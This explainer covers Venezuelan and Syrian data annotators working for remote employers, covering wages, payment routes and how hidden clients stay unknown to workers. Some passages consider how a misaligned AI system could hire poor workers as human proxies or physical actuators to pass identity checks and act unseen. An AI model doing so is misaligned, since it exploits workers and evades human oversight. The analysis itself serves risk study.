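# Workers in collapsed economies as a labour pool for remote employers, including AI systems

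## Why people in a collapsed economy take work from employers they never meet

Remote digital work is work that people find, do and deliver over the internet, often for someone in another country whom they never meet. Much of it is data annotation, which means labelling images, text, sound or video used to train or test AI systems. A remote digital employer is anyone who recruits, instructs and pays people online without meeting them. The employer is usually a firm, but it can also be a criminal group, a state or, since 2026, an AI agent, which is software that browses, sends messages and makes payments with little step-by-step human direction.

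Employers who never meet their workers have found many of them in collapsed economies, where incomes, jobs or the currency have fallen so far that ordinary local work no longer covers basic needs. Venezuelans and Syrians have labelled data for AI companies. Recruiters have used job adverts to find spies in Lebanon and to staff scam compounds, and handlers on the messaging app Telegram have paid Ukrainians for sabotage. These cases are relevant to concerns about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend and that run against human interests. Does economic collapse make people easier for such a system to use, or could a hidden employer recruit just as easily somewhere prosperous?

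### What a collapse does to the price of an hour

Two concepts from labour economics mostly explain why people take this work. A person's outside option is what she would live on if she refused an offer. Her reservation wage is the lowest pay she would accept.

A schoolteacher might work 160 hours a month for a salary worth $600, or $3.75 an hour. A website offers her $1 an hour to draw boxes around cars in photographs. Because the work is dull and the site sometimes fails to pay, she would switch only for at least 50 cents an hour more than she earns teaching. Her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept, is therefore $4.25, so she ignores the offer. Then the currency loses 99 per cent of its value while her salary in local money stays the same. Teaching now earns her $6 a month, or less than 4 cents an hour, and her reservation wage falls to about 54 cents. The website still offers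 $1 an hour, which is now nearly twice the lowest pay she would accept.

Refusing has also become expensive. Before the collapse she lost nothing by turning the website down. Afterwards a full month online would earn her $160, compared with $6 for teaching, so each month she refuses costs her $154, or about two years of teaching pay. Hardship might therefore make her less curious about the employer, because if she would take the job whatever she found out, she gains nothing by finding out.

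Venezuela's legal minimum wage had been frozen at 130 bolivars a month since March 2022 and was worth 14 US cents by December 2026, according to the news site Mundinews in *Venezuela cierra 2026 con salario mínimo más bajo Latinoamérica* (2026). In January of that year, a kilogram of meat cost more than $10, or 25 times the monthly minimum, according to Fortune's *Facing a 682% inflation rate, Venezuelans work three or more jobs* (2026). Those figures imply that the minimum was then worth about 40 cents. Hardly anyone lives on the legal minimum, however. The government adds bonuses, and Allwork.Space's *Venezuela Announces Pension, Minimum Income Raises As Worker Protests Intensify* (2026) reports that the total rose to $240 a month, from at most $190.

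The full package of $240 for 160 hours comes to $1.50 an hour, so a Venezuelan who receives it would not give it up for a dollar an hour online. She might well take online work in the evenings, though, because two such packages do not cover food for a family of five, which cost about $745 in October 2026 according to a teachers' federation estimate cited by Mundinews. The offer is more attractive still to anyone without a formal job, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela* puts half the population in informal self-employment. So although the 14-cent wage is correct, a remote employer has to pay more than it suggests.

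Online work often pays more than a dollar an hour. *Emerging practices to improve access to and working conditions* (UNDP, ILO and UNHCR, 2024) gives an average of $3.30 an hour for microtasks, the small jobs such as image labelling that platforms hand out in large numbers. That average is from 2021 and accounts for the unpaid time workers spend looking for tasks.

Legal restrictions can worsen a worker's alternatives to remote work as much as inflation can. Hackl's *Refugee work in the digital economy*, the record of a 2019 workshop, describes displaced people whose host countries bar them from large parts of the local economy, leaving distant employers among the few available to them. A Syrian engineer who may not work as an engineer in her host country has, like the teacher, poor alternatives to remote work.

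Collapse also differs from long-standing poverty in that it affects many people who are equipped to work online. Online work requires electricity, a phone or computer, some digital skill and often English, and the very poorest tend to lack several of these. In Hackl's collection, Meredith Byrne cites a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, in which 37 per cent of platform workers had a bachelor's degree and another 20 per cent a postgraduate one. Educated people who lose their salaries to a currency crash still have their degrees and laptops, so a collapsed middle-income country is an unusually good place to find capable people at low pay. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes highly educated Venezuelans turning to the data-work companies Appen and Remotasks.

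### Who can see whom

Clients usually reach workers through at least one intermediary, such as a platform, subcontractor, broker or recruiter. Payment reaches the worker through a bank, a transfer service or sometimes an agency that hands out cash. Each party sees a different part of the arrangement.

Clients know what the work is for but often know little about who does it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* quotes a researcher who interviewed staff at big companies and found that some did not know how many such workers they had. The same page describes work passing from 39 African countries to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung through subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research group SOMO, counts at least 30 intermediaries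 serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva compiled the list from public documents because Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used.

Intermediaries deal with both workers and clients, and control what passes between them. Some are outsourcing firms that employ or contract their own staff, and others are crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of registered people picks up tasks one by one. There may be several intermediaries between a worker and a client. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, 2025) rated Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that contracts some workers directly and reaches others through charities and small businesses, mainly in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Local organisations of this kind recruit and pay the workers, and UNDP, ILO and UNHCR point out that this helps people who have no bank account.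 But a refugee paid this way cannot tell even from the payment who the client is.

Workers see the task, the instructions and the rate, but may not be told who the client is. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) spent a year mapping data-work platforms and found projects identified by a nickname or a line of description, with no client named. Workers often had to sign non-disclosure agreements before starting. Appen, in its terms of use, told workers not to discuss confidential matters in outside groups and chats, which closes off the most obvious way for isolated workers to find out together what they are working on.

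Platforms commonly require workers to show a recognised identity document, but nobody has to give workers equivalent proof about the client. UNDP, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNHCR call the document requirement a possible "hard stop" for displaced people. The newest international law, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (June 2026), requires platforms to tell workers about their pay and deductions, their terms of engagement, and whether automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. It does not require platforms to name the client or state the purpose of the work, and Article 24 obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

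The employer at the top of the chain can also be a scam gang or an intelligence service that hires through a recruiter instead of a platform, and the job looks much the same to the worker.

### Not knowing and not asking

Workers in collapsed economies often say "I had no idea who it was for", which can mean several things. Three questions help establish how closely a worker scrutinized the job: did they try to find out who the employer was, did they try to find out what the work was for, and were they willing to refuse it because of the answers?

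Workers who never meet their employer differ in whether they could have found out who it was and what the work was for, whether they tried, and whether knowing or suspecting changed their choice. Opacity means that a worker could not identify the employer or the purpose even by trying. Checking means trying to find out, for example by searching the company's name, pressing the recruiter or comparing notes with others. Knowing acceptance means taking the work despite knowing or suspecting that the employer or purpose was bad.

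*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and published by the Pulitzer Center, reports that Appen held US defence contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, two of which mentioned Somali. Sanctions made it hard to pay people in Somalia, so the company looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, called Ismail in the article, worked from Kakuma, a remote refugee camp, transcribing recordings between 2015 and 2018. The clips lasted a couple of minutes and came in no order, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends asked one another what the work was about but could not tell.

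Ismail did what he could to check, but opacity kept him from finding out more. A former manager of the Somali teams, who had knowingly worked on military projects, recalled one that made him feel part of a war. He could not get further answers either, though he had a salaried job at the company. Hunger does not explain why either man could not learn more.

The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's own transcriptions went to a defence client, though Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, treats it as settled that Kenyan workers had unknowingly been serving the US military. Another of the Bureau's investigations, summarised in GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, found a clearer instance, in which gig workers in East Africa and South Asia unknowingly helped to build AI systems that the Russian state used to suppress dissent.

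Ismail wondered what the recordings were. A colleague might never have wondered, because the pay was good and her children needed to eat. Both would truthfully say that they did not know. A rule forcing Appen to name its clients would have answered Ismail's question, but it might have done nothing for the colleague, who wasn't asking. Only the colleague's failure to ask would be evidence that need makes people less curious, since a rich transcriber in Ismail's place would have been equally ignorant.

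A worker's silence is weak evidence that hardship made her check less if asking was pointless. People who learn that their questions go unanswered stop asking, whether or not they are poor. Showing that hardship itself reduces checking would require comparing people who face the same employer, with the same amount to discover, but who differ in what they could live on if they refused the work.

Workers' testimony about whether they knew what they were accepting can also mislead. Someone who suspected the truth and took the money has a strong reason to say later that she suspected nothing, especially if the work was a crime. Journalists mostly interview people who took the job, and seldom those who looked into the employer and declined, so interviews alone cannot show how common refusal is. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau that workers who learn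 afterwards what a project was for go on blaming themselves. That suggests some would have refused had they known. But she is campaigning for disclosure, and it is easier to regret a job afterwards than to refuse it at the time.

### Why an AI system might want people

An AI system acting against human interests could write, persuade, program and, with access to funds, pay people, but it would have no passport, face or hands. To pass the identity checks at banks, currency exchanges and work platforms, it would need a human proxy, a person who lends someone else their name, account, face, documents or voice. To collect a parcel or photograph a building, it would need a physical actuator, a person who carries out a physical act on instructions from someone who cannot or will not do it. One person can be both, for example by walking into a bank branch and opening an account for a stranger. Whether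 AI agents could hire such people in practice is a separate question.

This difference affects how well workers can scrutinise a job. An actuator sees the act and the place, and may guess the purpose of a request to photograph the fence of an air base. A proxy may see only a form and a payment, because the harm comes later, when somebody else uses the account.

Ordinary data work already includes tasks that resemble both. Dias found that "Spoofy Doo", a project on the outsourcing company Telus's platform, paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Another project bought photographs and short videos of people's identity documents, including passports and gun licences. Workers could not learn who the client was in either case. Dias treats both projects as part of the trade in AI training data, and there is no sign of anything more sinister. But they show that people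 will stage a scene or film their passport for a buyer they cannot name.

The identity-document project also weakens the idea that hidden employers depend on collapse. It recruited in the United States as well as in Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and the Philippines. Americans got $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The buyer paid more where reservation wages were higher, as any buyer with enough money can. The US communications workers' union CWA describes American data workers who work for the same technology companies on low wages and in poor conditions. There is also no worldwide shortage of willing workers. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR cite an estimate of 163 million profiles on web-based labour platforms, of which only 9.3 million had ever led to work.

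A worker hired for a physical task also has to be where the task is done, so a currency crash in Caracas doesn't help an employer who needs a parcel collected in Frankfurt. A proxy's papers have to satisfy the particular bank or platform that asks for them, and a document from a rich country may be more likely to be accepted.

However, collapse does lower wages, which matters far more to an employer who needs ten thousand annotators than to one who needs a single courier. It may also make people less likely to question an offer, even when there is something to find out. That effect, rather than low wages, would make a collapsed economy especially useful to an employer with something to hide, but wage data can't measure it. Testing for it would require comparing people in rich and collapsed economies who received the same suspicious offer, at a rate that was good by local standards, and counting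 how many in each group asked who was paying.

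## Venezuelans who label data for AI companies

Venezuela's economy collapsed just as carmakers began to need millions of labelled traffic images. Florian Schmidt, a professor in Dresden interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), said the timing looked "like a freak coincidence". Venezuela depended on oil, and when prices fell in the mid-2010s, political instability and sanctions made the slump worse. Around 2017, German manufacturers such as Volkswagen and BMW, alarmed by Tesla and Uber, put billions into self-driving cars, whose software learns from video frames in which a person has marked every vehicle, pedestrian and lane.

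Oskarina Fuentes, whom the magazine's reporters followed, was studying oil and gas engineering when she joined the labelling company Appen. She joined in about 2016, judging by an El País article summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*. Friends had told her that Appen, unlike other sites, actually paid. She worked during breaks from writing her thesis, on a laptop from a government scheme for schoolchildren, and saved $10 to $15 a week. An internship had led to a full-time job offer, but by the time she graduated the salary no longer covered basic living costs.

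### Whose workforce was three-quarters Venezuelan

By mid-2018, according to MIT Technology Review, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75 per cent of the workforce of each. Hive Micro belonged to the American start-up Hive, and Spare5 to another, Mighty AI. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* gives up to 75 per cent for "Mighty AI and Scale AI", but this is wrong about Scale AI. Founded in 2016, Scale AI recruited workers for its own platform, Remotasks, first in the Philippines and Kenya, and turned to Venezuela only in 2019. Uber bought Mighty AI that year and restricted access to Spare5, and many Venezuelans who had worked on Spare5 moved to Remotasks, which may explain the mistake.

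The numbers come from Schmidt's *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019), which used a web-traffic tool to see which countries each platform's visitors were in. The 75 per cent is therefore a share of website visitors, and a chart by the study's publisher, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2019), labels it that way. The figure does not show what share of the labelling Venezuelans did. By the same measure, 31 per cent of Remotasks' visitors in 2018 were in the Philippines and 31 per cent in India.

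The 200,000 figure is even rougher. Hive's chief executive told Schmidt that its crowd had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 in the first half of 2018. The Venezuelan share of Hive's traffic rose from 55 to 75 per cent during that year, which, applied to 300,000 workers, would mean between 165,000 and 225,000 Venezuelans on Hive alone. Spare5 claimed another 500,000 workers. Schmidt's estimate of "at least 200,000" for the two platforms together seems prudent, since people moved between them and some accounts must have been idle.

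The platforms had to do little recruiting. Schmidt found that workers arrived through friends, forums, YouTube and their own searches for online jobs. He interviewed three Venezuelans who worked on Spare5 (a prospective dentist and two engineering students). All three had trained friends and relatives to do the work, although they knew that more workers would probably push pay down. A Brazilian teacher and an Italian retailer on the same platform said their earnings had dropped sharply after the Venezuelans came, in one case from $100 a week to $50.

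### Remotasks Plus

Scale began recruiting heavily in Venezuela in 2019, with referral codes and a social media campaign that led people to expect good money. In early 2020 it built a Remotasks page just for Venezuelans and invited some of them to join a new programme, Remotasks Plus, which it described as a way to help people through a historic hardship. Remotasks normally paid by the task, so people who worked slowly or had slow connections earned less. Remotasks Plus promised a minimum hourly wage, bonuses, more training and the prospect of advancement. Within a month the pandemic had closed off much other work, and membership grew quickly.

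Many of the workers whom MIT Technology Review interviewed soon found that the system undercounted their hours and that the programme held them to higher standards, with a greater risk of suspension. A few months in, Scale stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, and in April it closed the programme and moved everyone back to ordinary Remotasks. Scale told the Venezuelans on their chat server that the programme had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment. One woman had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service marked as resolved without paying her.

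Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, replied that company records showed no outstanding payments from the programme. He said that members had received a specialised boot camp and that Remotasks offered 24-hour support in Spanish. The two accounts of the final payments are hard to reconcile, though a company that undercounts hours would also have records showing that it owed nothing.

*How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, uses Remotasks' own data on the hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments of every Venezuelan participant from March 2020 to April 2021, along with interviews with former members. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and many people who had started the work as a sideline came to live on it. A few contributors did most of the work, while the majority worked limited hours. The criteria for bonuses, sanctions and added hours were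 unclear. Participation fell markedly in 2021, and the researchers name worsening conditions as one reason.

Both the growth and the drop fit the idea of a reservation wage. A guaranteed hourly rate drew many people, and some left when the terms got worse, even though Venezuela offered them very little else. Because workers' hours are uneven, an employer who counts registrations will greatly overestimate how many people do substantial work for it.

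### What an hour paid

Andrea Paola Hernández, a reporter for the magazine, opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela to see what a beginner earned. In two hours she finished a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at one cent each. She received 11 cents, or 5.5 cents an hour. Park put the average for Venezuela at a little more than 90 cents an hour, about 16 times as much.

To earn 90 cents an hour on tasks like Hernández's, a worker would have to finish 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds, and receive the full price of one cent for each. Hernández received only 0.55 cents per task on average, so she would need to finish about 164 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. Her result shows how long a newcomer might work for almost nothing before earning close to Park's average. It does not disprove that average, because beginners are slow, spend time on unpaid training and see only the lowest-paid tasks.

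At 90 cents an hour, a labeller working 160 hours a month would earn $144. The average Venezuelan wage was $138 a month in 2022, so by Scale's own figure a full-time labeller earned about as much as an average employee. People on public-sector pay or without a job gained more. The three Venezuelans Schmidt interviewed had earned more on Spare5, at $1.50 to $2 an hour in 2018. They made between $20 and $50 a week, depending on how many tasks were available, and their families and neighbours thought them fairly well off. Mighty AI had recommended most of Schmidt's interviewees because they were especially successful, so few others are likely to have earned as much.

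In mid-2018 Scale advertised a price of $6.40 for labelling every pixel in a picture, which could take a person two hours without software. At 90 cents an hour, that labour cost $1.80, or 28 per cent of the price. Software shortens the job, but the platform also pays for reviewers, tools and training, so the remaining $4.60 isn't all profit. Still, Schmidt is surely right that the business could not have run on Western minimum wages.

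People who defend the work as a lifeline have a strong case for its low rates when they compare it with the alternatives. An investor in Scale told Bloomberg in 2019 that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. Fuentes, who has plenty of complaints about Appen, told the reporters, "I've survived because of this platform." Schmidt calls the work a lifeline for hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans. But the comparison doesn't justify much of what the Remotasks workers complained of, including uncounted hours, late payments and promises that Scale dropped within a year.

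### Who did the work, and what the money bought

In the fullest survey, *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire of more than 100 questions to 214 Venezuelans, 220 Argentines and 477 Brazilians between 2020 and 2023. They offered it as a paid task on Microworkers, an international platform, and for the Spanish-speaking countries also on Clickworker. They also interviewed 22 of the Venezuelans, for about 45 minutes on average.

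| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 data tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Spend the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Save the earnings | 55% | 34% | 24% |

Argentina is a useful comparison because it also had high inflation and workers there also wanted dollars. Two thirds of the Argentines in the survey treated data work as extra income, and over half saved what they earned. Registered employees in Argentina still earned an average of $614 a month in 2022. So inflation alone made earning dollars online attractive, but people came to depend on that income where they could also no longer buy food with local wages. The average Venezuelan in the survey did more tasks than the average Argentine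 but earned less, partly because Venezuelans accepted very low-paid ones.

The researchers do not claim that their respondents are representative, because nobody knows how many data workers there are or what they are like as a group. People who take a paid questionnaire on a microtask site may well need small sums more than those who don't. The respondents also came from general microtask sites, so their $70 a month is weak evidence of pay on Remotasks.

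### What workers asked about their clients

Annotators learned little about the companies they worked for. Each Appen task on Fuentes's screen came with a title, a client number instead of a name, the amount of work and the pay per unit. Some had no instructions. One showed a satellite picture of a forest with a key reading "tree" and "not trees". A mapping firm, a timber company or an army could want such a picture outlined, and Fuentes could not have told from the screen which of them was the client.

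The purpose of the labelling was easier to guess when the pictures showed traffic. Schmidt noticed that many of the photographs came from southern Germany, near the headquarters of the big carmakers, and concluded that the German car industry was among the platforms' main clients. He interviewed the heads of six platforms, but non-disclosure agreements prevented them from confirming any carmaker's name. Venezuelan workers, who lacked his access, were even less likely to find out. The platforms also used one name for clients and another for workers, so people who labelled for Scale saw the name Remotasks.

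Annotators might have cared about some of the client names hidden from them. By 2022 Scale's clients included Toyota, Lyft and OpenAI, and in February of that year the US Department of Defense chose the company as one of several suppliers under an agreement worth up to $249 million. MIT Technology Review does not connect Venezuelan annotators with defence work, but a Venezuelan who objected to working for the American military would have had trouble checking whether she was doing so.

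Workers did investigate their clients, mostly to find out whether and how they would pay. Interviewees told Tubaro and colleagues that they researched clients to understand what they expected. Fuentes's group on Telegram and Discord kept a list of client numbers to avoid, because some clients graded so harshly that a task could lead to suspension and the loss of any money not yet withdrawn. The Spare5 workers valued the company because it was "not a scam". These checks were quite skilled and would catch an employer who cheats, but they would probably miss a hidden employer with a bad purpose if it paid on time.

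Fuentes did know the name of one client, a social media company whose videos she had to judge for crimes and human rights violations. The magazine left the name out after an Appen spokesperson said that the company could punish her if it appeared. She had gone on the record despite threats of retaliation.

It is harder to tell whether workers would have refused a client on moral grounds. The survey covered education, income and working practices, and workers who never learn a client's name cannot refuse to work for that client in particular. Hive Micro gave people some of the most disturbing material, including terrorist images, for some of the lowest pay, and still attracted Venezuelans in enormous numbers. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that some also sold selfies for face-recognition datasets at $3 to $5 a set, while worrying about what else might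 happen to the pictures. This was a form of knowing acceptance, but of a risk to themselves.

Clients are hidden from workers in rich countries as well. One French worker in the same study checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client was an American technology company, but the work reached the worker through a Chinese platform, a Japanese website that advertised the job, a Spanish recruiter and an Italian firm that managed the work day to day. About two thirds of the French workers had another job, and most had little contact with other annotators and little wish to learn more about the work. The Venezuelans needed the money far more and talked to one another more often. In this comparison, the workers in greater need did more of the checking that protects their pay, but because the work was opaque, neither group could learn much else about it.

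Attempts to confront the platforms went badly. On Remotasks Plus, workers' questions were answered by trainers, recruiters and community managers, who were often contractors themselves and had no power to change anything. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said that Scale had removed him for being too vocal about falling pay and rising workloads. Park said that Scale took all complaints seriously and revoked access for reasons such as poor performance, fraud or spam. Tubaro and colleagues found that on the big marketplace platforms, even reporting a technical fault was so much trouble that workers sometimes gave up.

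### Breaking the platforms' rules

Venezuelan annotators found ways to get more work and better pay. Some used virtual private networks, which disguise a computer's location, to pose as residents of neighbouring countries and reach better-paid tasks. They wrote scripts and programmed keys to work faster. At one stage new Appen accounts got almost no work, so people bought established accounts on an underground market. Fuentes's group discovered that a member could open a task meant for someone else if that person sent her the link, and from then on they pooled their tasks. The platform paid for whatever they finished. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Torres Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) treats such practices as a form of labour agency. Workers elsewhere in Latin America followed the example of Venezuelan online groups.

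Appen considered some of this fraud and closed accounts for it. A remote employer may not know who its worker is, where she lives or whether she is the person who passed the test. A misaligned AI system that hired people this way would have the same problem, and it could not count on them to follow instructions just because they were poor.

Some clients did not want Venezuelan workers. At the time of the interviews, one platform allowed Venezuelans only 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects, partly to get a mix of nationalities and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Tubaro and colleagues blame power cuts, slow connections and old computers, so the collapse that made Venezuelans cheap to hire also made them less reliable. Some workers wrote scripts to get round the limit. Many believed that Colombians earned more for identical tasks. Park denied that Scale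 set pay by country, saying that it depended on the project. Appen said that it adjusted its rates to the local minimum wage and took pride in paying more than that, but Venezuela's legal minimum has fallen to 14 cents a month, so exceeding it guarantees workers very little.

### Fewer tasks

Work was becoming scarce well before chatbots could do it. After Spare5 closed to most workers and the pandemic began, Fuentes's Appen queue, once full at all hours, was empty for long stretches. By 2022 she earned $6 to $8 in a bad week, less than the $10 Appen required for a withdrawal. Occasionally she earned $300 in a few hours from a good task. She kept an alarm on her computer overnight and went for walks only at weekends. More workers were competing for the same jobs, and platforms had begun recruiting elsewhere. Scale ran boot camps across Asia, Africa and Latin America and advertised in Kenya,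 and the Venezuelan share of Remotasks logins fell.

Automation then took more of the simple tasks. The platforms had been using software to draft labels and people to correct them, so each improvement in the software left fewer corrections to make. In 2025 workers and researchers told Rest of World that the jobs had become scarce and poorly paid since the rise of generative AI. Fuentes was competing with thousands of others for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents. Rest of World also reported that she and 19 other Venezuelans took turns watching for new tasks, and whoever had insomnia kept watch for the rest. By October 2025 she was working on five platforms, according to AFP, which also described data work as a whole as booming. The decline therefore seems to have mainly affected the short, simple jobs that had drawn so many Venezuelans in.

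By then Fuentes was living in Colombia. She had crossed the border in early 2019 with enough money for a week's groceries, worked in call centres, and turned to Appen full time after a serious diabetes diagnosis. At first it paid her about what the call centre had, and she could rest at home. Millions of Venezuelans have emigrated, and her case shows that leaving a collapsed economy doesn't necessarily end dependence on a distant employer, because illness can worsen a worker's other job options just as a currency crash does.

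### Getting paid in Venezuela

Emigration solved one problem for Fuentes, who could use PayPal in Colombia. Inside Venezuela, few shops accept money from an electronic wallet, so workers have to exchange it through brokers on a black market full of scams and high commissions. Banks' caution about sanctions makes this worse. Scale struggled to move money into the country, and some workers waited weeks or months for their pay. At one point the company switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled bolívars better.

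Posada (2024), in *Navigating Digital Currencies*, concludes that workers do benefit from access to dollars but lose part of that benefit to a chain of payment companies. Contexts' *shedding the wealth*, which summarises his 38 interviews, lists platforms, digital banks and local brokers that each charge a fee. If each of the three took 5 per cent, a worker who had earned $10 would end up with $8.57. She would also risk the digital currency losing value before the money reached her. These obstacles hinder legitimate companies most. An employer who wanted to avoid banks altogether would find many people in Venezuela who already know how to receive and exchange digital money.

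Some of the barriers have eased in 2026. According to Maracara (2026), in *La desaceleración de noviembre oculta la inflación anual más alta del mundo*, the head of Venezuela's central bank said that more than a million people and 30,000 companies can now buy foreign currency through the banks, up from only about a thousand approved customers in January. He blamed the earlier restrictions on banks that went further than sanctions required and on lost ties with American banks. The gap between the official and unofficial exchange rates has narrowed to 13 or 14 per cent, so workers lose less when they change money officially. The sanctions remain and still block the state oil company, although American licences now allow oil imports (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Sanctions Explained*). In October the US Treasury renewed a permit for earthquake relief, OFAC's *General License No. 60A* (2026), which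 covers transfers of money for that purpose but has no provision for freelancers' pay.

The economy has improved by some measures. ПРАЙМ's *В Венесуэле инфляция в октябре стала самой низкой за 24 месяца* (2026) reports an official claim of 6.7 per cent growth in the third quarter, and monthly inflation in November was 3.7 per cent, the lowest in 26 months. But prices rose 307 per cent over the year to November, the highest rate in the world. The bolívar lost 67 per cent of its value against the dollar in the first ten months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Spends Most of $12.3 Billion in Oil Revenue* (2026).

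Dollars no longer fully protect workers against rising prices. Prices in dollars rose 40 per cent between January and early November, and a family needed more than four salaries to buy the basic basket of goods, according to Runrun.es' *Inflación en dólares acumula 40% en el año* (2026). An annotator who made the survey's average of $70 a month in January would have needed $98 by November to buy the same things, while platforms had less and less simple work to offer her.

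## Syrians and Syrian refugees who label data

Most Venezuelans found data work on their own, through open platforms such as Remotasks. Many Syrians got it through a social enterprise or charity that trained them, found the clients and passed on the pay. These intermediaries also decide whose projects to accept, so they can do some of the vetting that workers cannot do themselves.

Much of the testimony reached the public through one sociologist, Milagros Miceli of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. She did fieldwork in Bulgaria and leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers research their own workplaces. The project published the accounts from Lebanon and Syria below. The accounts are therefore not fully independent of one another, although an outside audit and one employer's figures allow some cross-checking.

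### Graduates in Lebanon

Lebanon gives registered Syrian refugees work permits only in agriculture, construction and cleaning. *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks* (Al Hammada, 2024) describes engineers and teachers working illegally as greengrocers. One refugee earned $50 a day monitoring aid projects while a less qualified non-Syrian colleague earned $200. Another collected data for a research company, which paid her $300 of the promised $800 because a laptop fault had made her late. When she objected, the company told her that she had no contract because a Syrian could not legally do the job.

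Al Hammada trained in medical laboratory technology. Since 2022 she has worked for Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that hires refugees and people in conflict zones. She leads a team of ten annotators, all graduates. She interviewed them about pay, stress and working hours, but does not say how many interviews she did. She assigns their daily tasks, so they may have kept some complaints from her.

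Humans in the Loop recruits by offering free courses and then giving paid projects to people who finish them. The company's *An exciting announcement* describes its first Lebanese pilot, in which the local branch of Techfugees, a non-profit that uses technology to help displaced people, taught more than 25 refugees in three days. Over 20 of them then did paid work such as labelling Arabic headlines and recording speech for virtual assistants.

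Al Hammada's team mostly cleans datasets by picking out unwanted images, for 1.4 to 4 euro cents an image. One annotator sorted 10,000 images for €140, enough for ten days' food. These projects take 7 to 14 days at four to seven hours a day, so the annotator earned between €1.43 and €5 an hour. The company's minimum in 2024 was €4 an hour, according to *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), the audit of the company for the Global Partnership on AI. The annotator would have reached that minimum only by finishing within 35 hours. Clients could also change their instructions after delivery, and the team then repeated the work without pay.

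Despite all this, annotators hardly ever turned a project down. An unemployed interior designer told Al Hammada that projects came too irregularly to refuse one, even at a bad time, and that with regular work they would sometimes say no. Projects could be months apart, which gave annotators a stronger reason to accept whatever was offered than if they had expected another offer the next week.

### Asylum seekers in Sofia

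An annotation firm in Sofia, Bulgaria, hired people who had fled countries where normal life had collapsed. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at this firm, which it does not name, and at another in Buenos Aires. Of the 25 people interviewed, 11 were from the Sofia firm: its founder, an intern, a project manager and eight annotators.

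The firm had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid them by the picture, and sometimes by the label, at rates that varied with difficulty. Most interviewees were content with the money and flexible hours but wanted steadier work. However, the founder had suggested whom to interview, and many interviewees spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. If they didn't mention a subject, that is therefore weak evidence that they had never thought about it.

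The firm found at least one annotator in a refugee camp. Miceli (2024), in *“I hope this isn’t for weapons.” How Syrian data workers train AI*, describes Fatma, who left Aleppo with her family at 17. They paid smugglers about €9,000 to get them to Finland, which sent them back to Bulgaria after six months. At 21 she was living in a camp in Sofia and helping in her father's hairdressing salon there. The firm taught her English and digital skills and gave her part-time work. Miceli mentions no work ban like Lebanon's, but Fatma lived in a camp and her education had been interrupted, so she had few other ways to earn money.

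### Annotators inside Syria

Syrians still in Syria could take local jobs, but these paid very little. Alyanak and colleagues put the minimum wage in April 2025 at €13 a month, or about 8 cents an hour, compared with a living wage of €1.80 an hour. Humans in the Loop's minimum of €4 an hour was 50 times the legal minimum. The company reaches people in Syria through a partner, the Roia Foundation. According to Humans in the Loop's *2025 Social Impact Report*, the foundation supplied 82 of the company's 168 active annotators in 2025, including some in Turkey.

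But it had few hours to offer. Its annotators earned an average of €1,421 in 2025, or €118 a month. The company says its minimum rate that year was €4.80 an hour, so they worked at most 296 hours on average, less than six a week.

Yasser Alrayes, a computer engineering student in Damascus who labels data, describes worse conditions at unnamed employers in his short film *Annotate to Educate* (2024). The film draws on his own experience and on informal conversations and interviews with an unstated number of colleagues.

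He complains mostly about unpaid time. To join a project, applicants complete test tasks that can take days, and Alrayes, in *From Energy Crises to Earnings Cuts*, adds that these tasks form part of the project's dataset. If so, the client gets usable labels from people it may then turn away. When a client rejects a batch, the whole team loses pay, often without learning why. One colleague, Moiad, signed up for five hours a day and then spent another five, unpaid, correcting mistakes.

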